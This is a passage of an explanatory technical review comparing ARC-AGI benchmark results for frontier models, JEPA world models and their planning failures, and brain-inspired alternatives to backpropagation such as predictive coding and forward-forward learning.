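| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider's setup |
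|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup but trails both OpenAI models in the provider's setup. The standard setup is better for comparing how well models take notes, while the provider's setup is closer to the product people use.

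ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the better setup also cost less, at $18,817 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. In the standard setup, more reasoning per move also lowered the cost. With no reasoning, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, about twice the cost and little more than half the score of the run with maximum reasoning. Understanding a game presumably leads to fewer wasted moves.

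#### Fewer actions than people

In the provider's setup with maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way, even after AI systems could complete the games. ARC Prize's founders, Chollet and Mike Knoop, also run Ndea, which is pursuing a different method, so they had no obvious reason to overstate the result.

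People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's run cost $17,332, enough to pay for about 1,360 human attempts, far more than the test requires. ARC Prize also estimates that a tester's brain uses the equivalent of 0.067 cents of electricity per game. Comparing that figure with Astra's bill would exaggerate the gap, because the bill also covers chips, buildings and profit.

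The action count excludes any training before the game began. Astra had learned from an enormous amount of text and code, and may have practised on many similar games. ARC Prize suspects that models had similar practice for the older puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used ARC's numbering for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Vakde goes further and argues that language models' scores on the puzzles mostly reflect how much artificial ARC data their developers trained them on.

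Results from smaller general models give this suspicion some support. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the second version and 2.55% on the games. The October release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. A less favourable test setup may explain part of the drop, but a high score on the puzzles clearly doesn't guarantee that a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The leading models evidently have some ability beyond what practice with coloured grids provides.

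#### Rules that the model writes for itself

ARC Prize found that in its notes, Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic description, with objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it had made up for that game. One note reduced a position to the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced. Another listed which mechanisms to extend or retract, in what order and to what length. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but less precisely.

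Astra also wrote programs when it had access to a computer. For the maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for patrols, and then wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. In a single game, it built a small library like those DreamCoder builds over many tasks.

Schema's results had already shown that explicit rules help in these games. Astra adds evidence that a large network can devise such rules by itself. Its notes are better evidence of this than the separate tests with programs, because Astra also wrote notes in the standard setup, where it had no tools. The tests with programs don't isolate the model's own ability, since ARC Prize's human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

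### Cheap specialists and an efficient generalist

Advocates of smaller systems can point to three years of contests in which specialized systems scored close to general models at far lower cost. In 2024 the contest's top score on the first version was 55.5%, and ARC Prize (2024) noted with surprise that entrants using large commercial models and a thousand times the computing budget did about equally well. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and needed 172 times the computation to reach 87.5%, according to Chollet's announcement, quoted in Willison (2024). In late 2025 NVARC solved 24% of the second version's puzzles at 20 cents each, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% at $2.20 each and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro solved 54% at about $30 each. By December 2026 Chen had scored 91.25%, less than five points behind GPT-6.2, at no more than about 42 cents a puzzle.

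This reading is probably right that most of what a large model knows is irrelevant to the puzzles, and that paying for it to solve them is waste. But the comparison doesn't satisfy the efficiency checklist, because the contest figures leave out the cost of pretraining and design, and it covers only one narrow task. The high-scoring small systems whose workings are public are also neural networks trained by gradient descent, so this isn't a contest between paradigms. The strongest purely symbolic entry, AlexNot, is extremely cheap but scored 13.33%.

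Defenders of large-scale deep learning can reply that Chollet built the ARC-AGI series to expose how slowly models learn new skills, and that models have largely overcome this weakness on the test without a successor to deep learning. GPT-6 Astra learned hidden games with fewer actions than most people need, six months after the best model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize agrees that the result is a major advance but doesn't call it general intelligence, because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals.

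The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they define experience, the denominator in Chollet's formula, differently. If experience means the moves Astra made in a new game, Astra is more efficient than the median tester. If it also includes the text Astra was trained on, Astra is far less efficient than the tester, as is every other large language model. CompressARC has almost no experience but only modest skill. Nobody has yet built a system that learns from as little data as CompressARC and handles as wide a range of tasks as Astra.

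A specialist model is better value for solving thousands of puzzles of one known kind, but Astra has a large advantage on unfamiliar problems. It learned each game without any change to its weights, while Vakde's model needs training to represent even one new rule. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If small systems can be adapted to it for a few dollars and with a few weeks of work, that will be much better evidence of their general efficiency than another high score on coloured grids.

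## Predicting in a learned representation: JEPA world models

A system that plans must predict what its actions will do. GPT-6 Astra did this in the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing out each game's rules in symbols, which is practical when the world is a small grid of coloured cells. Even a small colour frame from a robot's camera contains nearly 200,000 numbers, and nobody knows how to write rules for all of them. Researchers therefore train world models, which are networks that learn from recordings to predict what will happen next, often after a given action. They disagree about whether these networks should predict the next picture or only a compressed description of it.

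### LeCun's argument against predicting pixels

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and proposes a design built around a world model that predicts learned representations. The argument for this design is that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the path of a moving object, which a model can predict, with the exact position of every blade of grass in a field, which a model can't predict but would have to specify to generate the next frame.

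Suppose a white ball covers 100 pixels of a black wall, and a tree beside it covers 10,000 pixels that flicker at random between black (0) and white (1). The best guess for each tree pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25, or 2,500 for the whole tree. Putting the ball in entirely the wrong place adds only 200 to the loss, even though the ball is all that matters to a robot that has to catch it.

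A network wastes capacity on details it can partly predict, such as the usual texture of leaves or the way light moves across them. Learning these details takes weights and computation but seldom helps a robot decide what to do. Purely random flicker doesn't use up capacity, because no amount of learning reduces the prediction error it causes.

Generative world models learn to produce images. Dreamer compresses each frame into an internal state and predicts the next state, but its training also requires it to reconstruct the frame. A controller then practises inside the model's predictions. Genie generates whole interactive worlds that respond to a player's actions. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that many generative models also learn from rewards, while LeCun's approach needs only recordings of what happened. Dreamer and LeCun's approach both predict a compressed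 state, but only Dreamer's state must contain enough information to reconstruct the frame.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a learned representation of a scene, so it doesn't have to predict every detail. This lets it leave out unpredictable details such as the motion of leaves, but it may also leave out something important, such as a ball. LeCun's argument works only if the predictable parts of a scene are also the useful ones, and often they aren't. For example, patterned wallpaper is perfectly predictable but of no use to a robot.

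### How a JEPA learns

Training repeats four steps:

1. An encoder E turns the visible input x, such as the current frame, into a list of numbers, E(x).
2. A second encoder turns the target y, such as the next frame or a hidden part of the video, into another list, E′(y).
3. A predictor P takes E(x), together with the action a or the position of the hidden part, and predicts the target's list.
4. The loss is the distance between the prediction and the target, ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖², and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce it.

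The second encoder may be a copy of the first or the same network. In either case, the system produces its own targets, so it can reach zero loss with a representation that contains no information. This happens if the encoders give the same output c for every input and the predictor always outputs c. Researchers call this failure collapse. In a milder form, the representation varies, but only along a few of its many dimensions. Generative models avoid the problem because their targets come from the camera. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) acknowledge that reconstruction is well suited to preventing collapse.

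V-JEPA 2 uses the older cure, a slowly updated target network. If θ stands for the encoder's weights and θ̄ for the target network's, then after each training step

θ̄ ← τ · θ̄ + (1 − τ) · θ.

With τ = 0.999, for example, the target network moves a thousandth of the way towards the encoder at each step. Backpropagation treats the target network's outputs as fixed, so gradient descent can't reduce the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions. This usually prevents the networks from learning a constant output, but such an output would still score perfectly if training reached it. Maes and colleagues add that the procedure doesn't, in general, minimise any well-defined quantity, which makes it hard to analyse.

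The newer way to prevent collapse is to add a penalty for it to the loss. Balestriero and LeCun want the representations of many inputs to form an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that is equally wide in every direction and follows a bell curve along each. They chose this shape because nobody knows in advance what the representation will be used for, and a task that depends on a direction in which the cloud is thin will be harder to learn. They prove that, for a fixed total spread, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the expected error of several simple methods that might later learn from the representation.

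Checking the shape of a cloud with hundreds of dimensions is difficult, but checking a single dimension is easy. Their penalty, SIGReg, therefore projects the cloud Z onto M random directions u₁, …, u_M and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve, using a statistical test T:

SIGReg(Z) = (1/M) · Σ T(Z · uₘ).

If every possible projection is a standard bell curve, a theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that the whole cloud is an isotropic Gaussian. A collapsed representation projects to a single spike in every direction and incurs a large penalty. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA for control, has the full objective

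L = ‖P(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z),

where z_t is the representation of frame t and a_t the action taken. Its developers use 1,024 directions and λ = 0.1. Only λ needs tuning, while the one earlier JEPA that learned control from raw pixels without a pretrained encoder had six such settings. The method still depends on backpropagation, unlike AXIOM, a brain-inspired world model that does without it.

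SIGReg makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. LeJEPA trained stably with more than 60 architectures, including one with 1.8 billion weights. But in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) report that 3 of 36 training runs of a small text JEPA collapsed at the usual penalty weight, as did runs at every other weight they tried. Limiting the size of the gradients prevented most of these collapses. The theory behind the target is also open to question. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that SIGReg doesn't produce an isotropic Gaussian, and that the prediction loss works against one. In an isotropic Gaussian, a point's distance from the centre is independent of its direction, but the prediction loss makes them dependent. When they stopped requiring independence,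 the network reached LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet-1k in 4.7 times fewer passes over the data and ended 1.8 points higher, a substantial gain, though only over another JEPA.

### Planning towards a goal image

A JEPA that has learned the effects of actions can plan without any further training. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a goal representation z_g. The planner then looks for the actions whose predicted outcome after H steps, ẑ_H, has the lowest cost:

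C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖².

Most of these systems search with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws several hundred random action sequences, predicts the outcome of each and keeps the few that score best. It then fits a distribution to those few, draws the next batch from it, and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out the first one or few actions of the best plan, then observes its surroundings and plans again so that prediction errors don't build up.

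The planner does not have to generate images, so evaluating each candidate action sequence takes little compute. But the method works only if states that are close in the representation are also close in the world, which the training objective does not require.

### V-JEPA 2: a million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, is the largest test of the idea on real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the representations of those parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. The recordings included failures and had no labels for the task or its outcome. The finished system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two laboratories that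 had contributed no training data.

One baseline was Octo, a network that turns images directly into actions and had been trained on more than a million robot recordings. The other was Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia with 7 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned both on recordings from the same robot dataset. Each success rate below comes from ten attempts in the second laboratory.

| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
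|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Planning time per action | none | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

The comparison with Cosmos is the most direct evidence for LeCun's argument. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds, while Cosmos took four minutes to evaluate 800, or about 150 times longer per candidate. Avoiding image generation explains only part of that difference, because Cosmos also has 23 times as many weights as V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor. Assran and colleagues believed they were the first to report using Cosmos for robot control, and a smaller video model designed for planning would be a stronger baseline.

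The robot also needed help with the pick-and-place tasks. The researchers gave it three pictures in sequence, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

The 62 hours are not impressive once the video pretraining is counted. A million hours is about 170 years of waking life, far more than any child needs to learn to pick up a cup. Developers can reuse the pretraining for many robots and tasks, as they do with language models, but V-JEPA 2 doesn't learn as efficiently as people and animals. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one point.

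### LeWorldModel and LeWAM

LeWorldModel is a small JEPA for narrow tasks, with 15 million weights, and it trains from scratch in a few hours on one graphics card. DINO-WM, the main system it is compared with, also plans in a learned representation, but uses the encoder from DINOv2, a vision model trained on about 124 million images. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. Neither system predicts pixels, so the speedup comes from describing each frame more compactly, with about 200 times fewer tokens.

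*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a common platform. On Push-T, where a disc has to push a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of attempts and DINO-WM in 92%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, LeWorldModel scored 72% and DINO-WM 86%. A network that imitated recorded actions, without a world model, scored 84% on the cube task. LeWorldModel, which takes very little compute to train, is therefore competitive on some simple tasks, but a world model doesn't guarantee an advantage over imitation.

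*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) combines the two approaches by training one network of about 17 million weights both to predict the next representation and to propose actions. The network learns to propose actions by flow matching, which trains it to turn random noise into a recorded action sequence through a series of small changes. The loss adds the error of these proposals to the two terms of LeWorldModel's objective. When LeWAM plans, it starts with its own proposals instead of random actions. It then improves each proposal by gradient descent through the world model, adjusting the actions to reduce the remaining distance to the goal.

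All the headline gains are measured against LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method, in simulation:

| Measure | LeWorldModel | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ten tasks, average | 50.9% | 93.5% |
| Success on tasks with much physical contact | 28.6% | 89.7% |
| Success with the goal 100 steps away, four tasks | 10.9% | 46.2% |
| Plans per second | 1.62 | 52.50 |

The last row is a 32.3-fold speedup. The improvements are large, particularly on contact tasks such as hanging up a tool, where small errors can ruin a plan. But much of the improvement probably comes from imitation, since LeWAM averaged 86.7% on four tasks when it carried out its proposals directly, without planning. Planning still added 14.7 percentage points on Push-T.

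Success on real robots was much lower. Fu and colleagues compared four systems on three tasks, with 30 attempts at each.

| System | Successes in 90 attempts | Billion operations per sequence of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 35 | 270.0 |
| LeWAM with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder | 32 | 270.2 |
| LeWAM | 30 | 270.2 |
| π0.5 | 26 | 3,603.6 |

LeWAM did about as well as π0.5, a general robot model, with one-thirteenth of the computation. But Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, did at least as well as LeWAM with the same amount of computation, so predicting representations can't explain the saving over π0.5. The experiment shows that a JEPA's training can produce a usable robot controller, but it doesn't test planning with a world model in the physical world, because all four systems carried out their actions directly.

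### The study with 109 million parameters

The claim that attracted the most attention comes from *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which Balestriero and LeCun posted on 29 October 2026. In it, a JEPA with 109 million parameters outscored Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. The French technology site Numerama reported the claim as a small, well-fed model forming a better picture of the world than a giant one (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*).

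Balestriero and LeCun were testing an idea that earlier researchers had named after Plato. It holds that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, come to represent the world in the same way as they grow. The test uses 1,024 images with captions. A vision model, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the text model under test does the same for each caption. For every pair i, the researchers find the ten images closest to image i and the ten captions closest to caption i, and count how many items appear in both sets:

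alignment = average over i of |image neighbours(i) ∩ caption neighbours(i)| / 10.

If a photograph of a surfer has photographs of nine other surfers and a sailing boat as its neighbours, a well-aligned text model will place the captions of those ten pictures near the surfer's caption. Random neighbours would give a score of about 0.01.

On average, the small JEPA shared 1.84 of its ten neighbours with DINOv2 (a score of 0.184), and Qwen2.5-72B shared 1.54 (0.154). The JEPA also led when the researchers used other vision models or a different measure of similarity. One of its four training runs scored only 0.121, but the average across all four was 0.168, still higher than any language model's score.

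This measure tests whether a text model groups captions the way a vision model groups pictures. It doesn't test whether the model can answer a question, write a sentence, follow an argument, predict an event or choose an action, so "a better picture of the world" is too broad a description of agreement with DINOv2. The small JEPA can't write, since it only turns text into numbers. The paper's theorem assumes that the network compares two representations directly, so it doesn't cover JEPAs that use a learned predictor to forecast the effects of actions. The study therefore provides no evidence about world models.

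#### Where the advantage comes from

The paper's controls are more informative than its comparison with Qwen. Balestriero and LeCun trained three networks of the same size on the same texts, with 900 million samples each. The successful JEPA was trained to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same picture, and scored 0.184. A network trained to predict the next token scored 0.111, and a JEPA that compared two damaged copies of a single text scored 0.088.

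An ordinary JEPA was therefore worse than next-token prediction, and the advantage came from information about which texts describe the same scene. The objective matters too, because next-token prediction hardly benefits from this information. In a smaller experiment, training a next-token predictor on pairs of captions for the same image raised its alignment with an image network from 0.042 to 0.043.

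Training this JEPA requires knowing which texts belong together. On the large dataset, each picture came with one text from the web and two written by an image captioner, which combined a language model of 8 billion weights with a vision model trained on pairs of images and text. In a smaller run, Balestriero and LeCun replaced the captioner's texts with a paraphrase written without access to the picture, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Much of what the JEPA learned about how scenes look therefore came from a model that had already learned to connect images with words. A full comparison of the resources used should include that model's training.

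The paper also reports that the JEPA needs 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same alignment. Each JEPA sample contains three texts, so it needs 14 times fewer tokens. The true saving may be smaller, because the researchers tuned the training settings only for the JEPA and didn't score the next-token model earlier in its training, when it may already have reached the same level.

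The JEPA's advantage over next-token prediction did last as the systems grew, which is one demanding condition to meet. The gap widened from 0.037 to 0.046 with more data, and to 0.073 with still more data and a larger network. Extrapolating this trend very far would be unwise, because a formula fitted to shorter runs overestimated the JEPA's performance on another test when training continued for four times as long.

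The alignment also has practical value. Balestriero and LeCun matched captions to images using only the shape of the two sets of representations, without any examples of captions paired with their images. When the system then sorted pictures into a hundred categories, the right category was among its top five guesses 64.4% of the time with the small JEPA and 47.6% with Qwen3-8B, which is 70 times larger. A small JEPA can evidently be better than a much larger language model for connecting text with images, though neither result is strong evidence of either model's general ability.

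#### AMI Labs

Both researchers list AMI Labs, LeCun's company, among their affiliations. It has raised $1.03 billion, but its public output is still small for that sum. The October paper came with code and a demonstration that captions pictures, using a language model to produce the sentences. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta, and LeWorldModel and LeWAM came mostly from universities. AMI Labs does not appear to have released a commercial product or a large world model of its own. Investors take the idea seriously, but their funding is not evidence that it is efficient.

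### Plans that fail when the background changes colour

In May 2026, Maes and colleagues, including LeCun, reported that LeWorldModel succeeded far less often at Push-T when they changed the colours in the scene. It succeeded in 50.8% of attempts before the changes, in a harder test than the one where it had scored 94%. Its success fell to 6.0% with a new background colour, 12.0% with a new disc colour and 22.0% with a new block colour. DINO-WM was less sensitive to colour but started from only 20.0%. These results conflict with LeCun's argument, which predicts that JEPAs should be good at ignoring irrelevant details such as background colour. However, the researchers tested only models that plan in a representation, so a generative model might have failed too.

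The training objective may explain this. Prediction favours features that are easy to predict, and SIGReg requires the representations to differ from one another. Encoding a background that varies between recordings but stays still within each one satisfies both. Fu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that JEPAs can favour such persistent distractions. A JEPA can also fail to represent important objects when they are small. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a version of LeWorldModel whose representation barely responded to actions. Neither the moving tool nor the objects could be recovered from it, and the planner could not tell good actions from bad ones.

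Planning can also fail when a representation contains everything the planner needs, if distances in the representation don't match distances in the task. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, reproduced LeWorldModel on a task where an agent moves between two rooms. The distance between representations stopped growing once the agent was about 80 units from the goal. Beyond about 120 units it shrank, so the planner could reduce the measured distance to the goal by moving away from it. Singh replaced only the measure of distance, without retraining the model, and success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis and proposes measuring distance through a chain of neighbouring states instead of in a straight line.

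Advocates can fairly reply that researchers found and repaired these faults within months. The representation that barely responded to actions recovered when its developers also trained it to infer the action taken between two frames. *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates what the agent can control from what it can't, and was the only model in its tests that didn't collapse when the scene contained distractions. The model in *AdaJEPA* (2026) keeps adjusting its weights during use, which helped with blur, noise and changes in lighting.

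The repairs are encouraging, but they weaken the original argument. Several of them use actions to determine what is relevant, which suggests that predicting the future isn't enough by itself. They were also tested on small simulated tasks, and nobody has shown that they work together in one system.

### Missing opponents

The most serious gap in the evidence is that no one appears to have compared a JEPA with a leading 2026 model on the same robot task, under the same rules, counting all the resources each used. Existing tests compare JEPAs with Octo, Cosmos, π0.5 and one another. The largest language models in the alignment study, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, date from 2024, and the study tested them on something their developers never trained them to do.

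Language models have started to do what LeCun said they couldn't. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general language models control of a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. This result can't be compared with LeWAM's 93.5%, because the tasks and robots were different and LeWAM had trained on recordings of each task. A simulated world is also much simpler than a real one, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are helpless in the physical world.

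Advocates can reasonably reply that JEPA world models need less computation per action. LeWAM needs 270 billion operations to produce a sequence of actions on a real robot, as many as a language model with 27 billion weights uses for five tokens. A robot that has to react many times a second can't wait for a large model to reason about each movement. The advantage shrinks if the language model writes a control program in advance, as in RHO, and disappears when the comparison is with a small imitation network such as Diffusion Policy.

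They can also reply that JEPAs for control are still tiny. LeWAM's planning model has 17 million weights, and Fu and colleagues train a separate one for each task and robot. Maes and colleagues suggest that reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions may require both better designs and systematic scaling. That may be right, but a method that needs large networks and vast amounts of video to become reliable will lose some of the efficiency that makes it attractive now. Nobody has measured a scaling exponent for JEPA planning that would show how much.

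Another limitation is that most JEPA planners need a picture of the desired result, while people usually describe what they want in words. *JEPA Dots* (2026) adds a representation of the written instruction. It succeeded in 84.9% of attempts at language-guided robot tasks, while controllers that used a pretrained V-JEPA 2.1 encoder reached at most 69.9%. The paper also lists results for larger robot models, but those come from different test procedures.

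JEPAs can be combined with language models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's video encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos, and in 2025 the combined system achieved the best results on several tests among systems of about 8 billion weights. The JEPA encoder handles vision, while the conventionally trained language model interprets the question and writes the answer.

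## Learning rules modelled on the brain

A JEPA changes what a network predicts, but the network still learns by backpropagation. Some researchers want to replace backpropagation with a learning rule that a brain could plausibly use. They hope this will let networks learn from fewer examples and train on cheaper hardware, but evidence for one of these savings is not evidence for the other.

### What a brain would need to run backpropagation

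Backpropagation's update for w₁ in the two-weight chain y = w₂f(w₁x) contains w₂, and in a deep network, as Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, explain, each weight's update depends on all the weights further downstream. To compute such updates, a brain would need three things that it is not known to have:

- Exact backward weights: the error has to return through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones. A separate return path would have to match the forward path and keep matching it as learning changes it.
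- Separate phases: the network has to finish its forward calculation before it sends the error back.
- Stored activity: each neuron has to keep a record of its forward activity until the error arrives.

A graphics card can easily carry out every step of backpropagation, so biological implausibility is no reason for an engineer to give it up. To be worth adopting, a more brain-like rule would have to learn faster or suit machines in which moving data between distant parts takes the most time or energy.

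### Locality

A learning rule is local if it changes each connection using only signals available at that connection or layer. *SpatialPC* (Prada, Matsumoto and Mali, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which places computing units in space and divides time into rounds. In each round, a unit may update its memory using only its own memory and that of units within a fixed distance. The correct answer enters only at the output.

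This definition limits how fast any local rule can learn from an error. In a chain of 1,000 layers, information about the error needs 999 rounds to reach the first layer. Spreading units over a flat surface can shorten this delay, because the distance across the surface grows only with the square root of the number of units. Prada and colleagues found a way to wire 65,536 units so that one calculation can pass through all of them in turn, yet no unit is more than 258 steps from the output. They prove that no local rule on a flat surface can improve on this square-root growth. Their training experiments used at most 256 units and reached 97.6% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

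### Four local rules

#### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016, sends the error back through fixed random weights. For the two-weight chain, with output error e = y − t and target t, the updates are

Δw₂ = −η · e · h and Δw₁ = −η · b · e · f′(w₁x) · x.

The only change from backpropagation is that a random number b replaces w₂. In a wide network, b becomes a table of random numbers.

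This can work even when b and w₂ start with opposite signs. Suppose b, x and h are positive, w₂ is negative and the output is too low. The rule raises w₁ and therefore h, which at first lowers the output further. But the rule also raises w₂, because e is negative and h is positive. Once w₂ becomes positive, the forward weights have adapted to the random feedback, and raising h raises the output.

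The feedback can also adapt to the forward weights. *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2026) describes SAM, Liao and colleagues' model, which has one stream of neurons for activity and another for teaching signals. Connections between the streams start out disordered, and correlated activity gradually brings them into agreement. They are guaranteed to agree only under assumptions such as matched learning rates in the two directions.

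#### Predictive coding

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next. The network first adjusts its activities to reduce the prediction errors, and only then changes its weights. Leaving out the curve f, the chain has two errors, ε₁ = h − w₁x and ε₂ = o − w₂h, where o is the activity of the output unit. The energy is

F = ½ε₁² + ½ε₂².

With the input fixed at x and the output fixed at the target, the network repeats the first step below until h stops changing, then makes the two weight changes:

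h ← h + α(w₂ε₂ − ε₁), then Δw₁ = η · ε₁ · x and Δw₂ = η · ε₂ · h.

With x = 1, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and a target of 3, the forward pass gives h = 1 and an output of 2, which is 1 too low. When α = 0.1, h moves from 1 to 1.2, 1.3 and 1.35, and eventually settles at 1.4. The remaining errors are ε₁ = 0.4 and ε₂ = 0.2, so the rule raises w₁ by 0.40η and w₂ by 0.28η. Backpropagation would also raise both weights, but in different proportions, by 2η and 1η respectively.

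The disagreement disappears if the target pulls on the output only weakly. Training adds β · ½(o − t)² to the energy, with β small, lets both h and o settle, and divides the weight changes by β.

| Pull towards the target | Change in w₁ (× η) | Change in w₂ (× η) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output fixed at the target | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
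| β = 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 1.96 |
| β = 0.001 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Backpropagation | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With a weak pull, h stays close to its forward value, and ε₂ is close to β times the amount by which the output falls short. At rest, ε₁ = w₂ε₂, which multiplies the same factors as backpropagation. The settling step also uses w₂ to carry the error back, so standard predictive coding still needs backward weights that match the forward ones.

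#### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation extends the weak pull to any system that settles into a state of low energy, including some electrical circuits. The system settles once on its own and once with the pull, and each weight changes according to the difference:

Δw = −(η/β) · [∂F/∂w in the pulled state − ∂F/∂w in the free state].

If a connection between units with activities sᵢ and sⱼ contributes −w·sᵢ·sⱼ to the energy, this becomes

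Δw = (η/β) · [sᵢsⱼ in the pulled state − sᵢsⱼ in the free state].

The formula uses only quantities available at the two ends of the connection, although the free state must be stored somewhere while the system settles again. In a predictive coding network, all the errors are zero in the free state, so the second term is zero. The rows with a value of β in the table above are therefore also examples of equilibrium propagation.

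#### Forward-forward

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm (2022) sends no error backwards between layers. It shows the network real examples, such as an image with its correct label, and false ones, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. The strength of its response is its "goodness", the sum of its squared activities, g = Σzᵢ². With s = 1 for a real example, s = −1 for a false one and a threshold θ, the layer's own loss is log(1 + exp(−s(g − θ))). For an active unit i with input xⱼ, gradient descent on this loss gives

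Δwᵢⱼ = 2η · s · zᵢ · xⱼ / (1 + exp(s(g − θ))).

If the threshold is 2 and a real example produces a goodness of 1, the fraction 1/(1 + exp(s(g − θ))) is 0.73 and the weights change a lot. At a goodness of 5, the fraction is 0.05 and the weights change little, because the layer already classifies the example as real.

None of the four rules removes every implausible feature of backpropagation:

| Rule | Backward weights | Phases | What the network must store |
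|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | exact copies | forward, then backward | activity of every layer |
| Feedback alignment | fixed random numbers | forward, then backward | activity of every layer |
| Predictive coding | exact copies in the standard form | settling, then weight change | current activity |
| Equilibrium propagation | equal strength in both directions | free settling, then pulled settling | usually the free state |
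| Forward-forward | none between layers | real examples and false examples | activity of one layer at a time |

### How far the rules scale

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, tested feedback alignment and target propagation, a related family of rules. Many versions did well on MNIST but fell far behind backpropagation on harder datasets of photographs, including ImageNet. Later that year, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* reported results close to backpropagation's when the backward weights had the same signs as the forward weights but not the same sizes. The backward weights may therefore not need to copy the forward weights exactly, though purely random feedback seems to lose too much information.

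Predictive coding took longer to reach large-scale tests. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) called scalability the field's most important open problem and criticized researchers for avoiding it. Innocenti and colleagues then identified two reasons why deep predictive coding networks failed. Signals faded or exploded as they passed through many layers, and the activities took longer to settle as networks grew deeper. Rescaling each layer according to the network's width and depth solved only the first problem, but this was enough to train networks of up to 128 layers, which reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST in five passes over the data. Settings tuned on a small network also worked on a large one, which avoids computationally intensive tuning of the large one.

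A network with a few layers can also reach 98% on MNIST, so the advance was in the depth of the network rather than the difficulty of the task. Innocenti and colleagues left open whether their method saves any computation or memory. According to Prada and colleagues, other researchers have since trained predictive coding networks with 1,000 layers.

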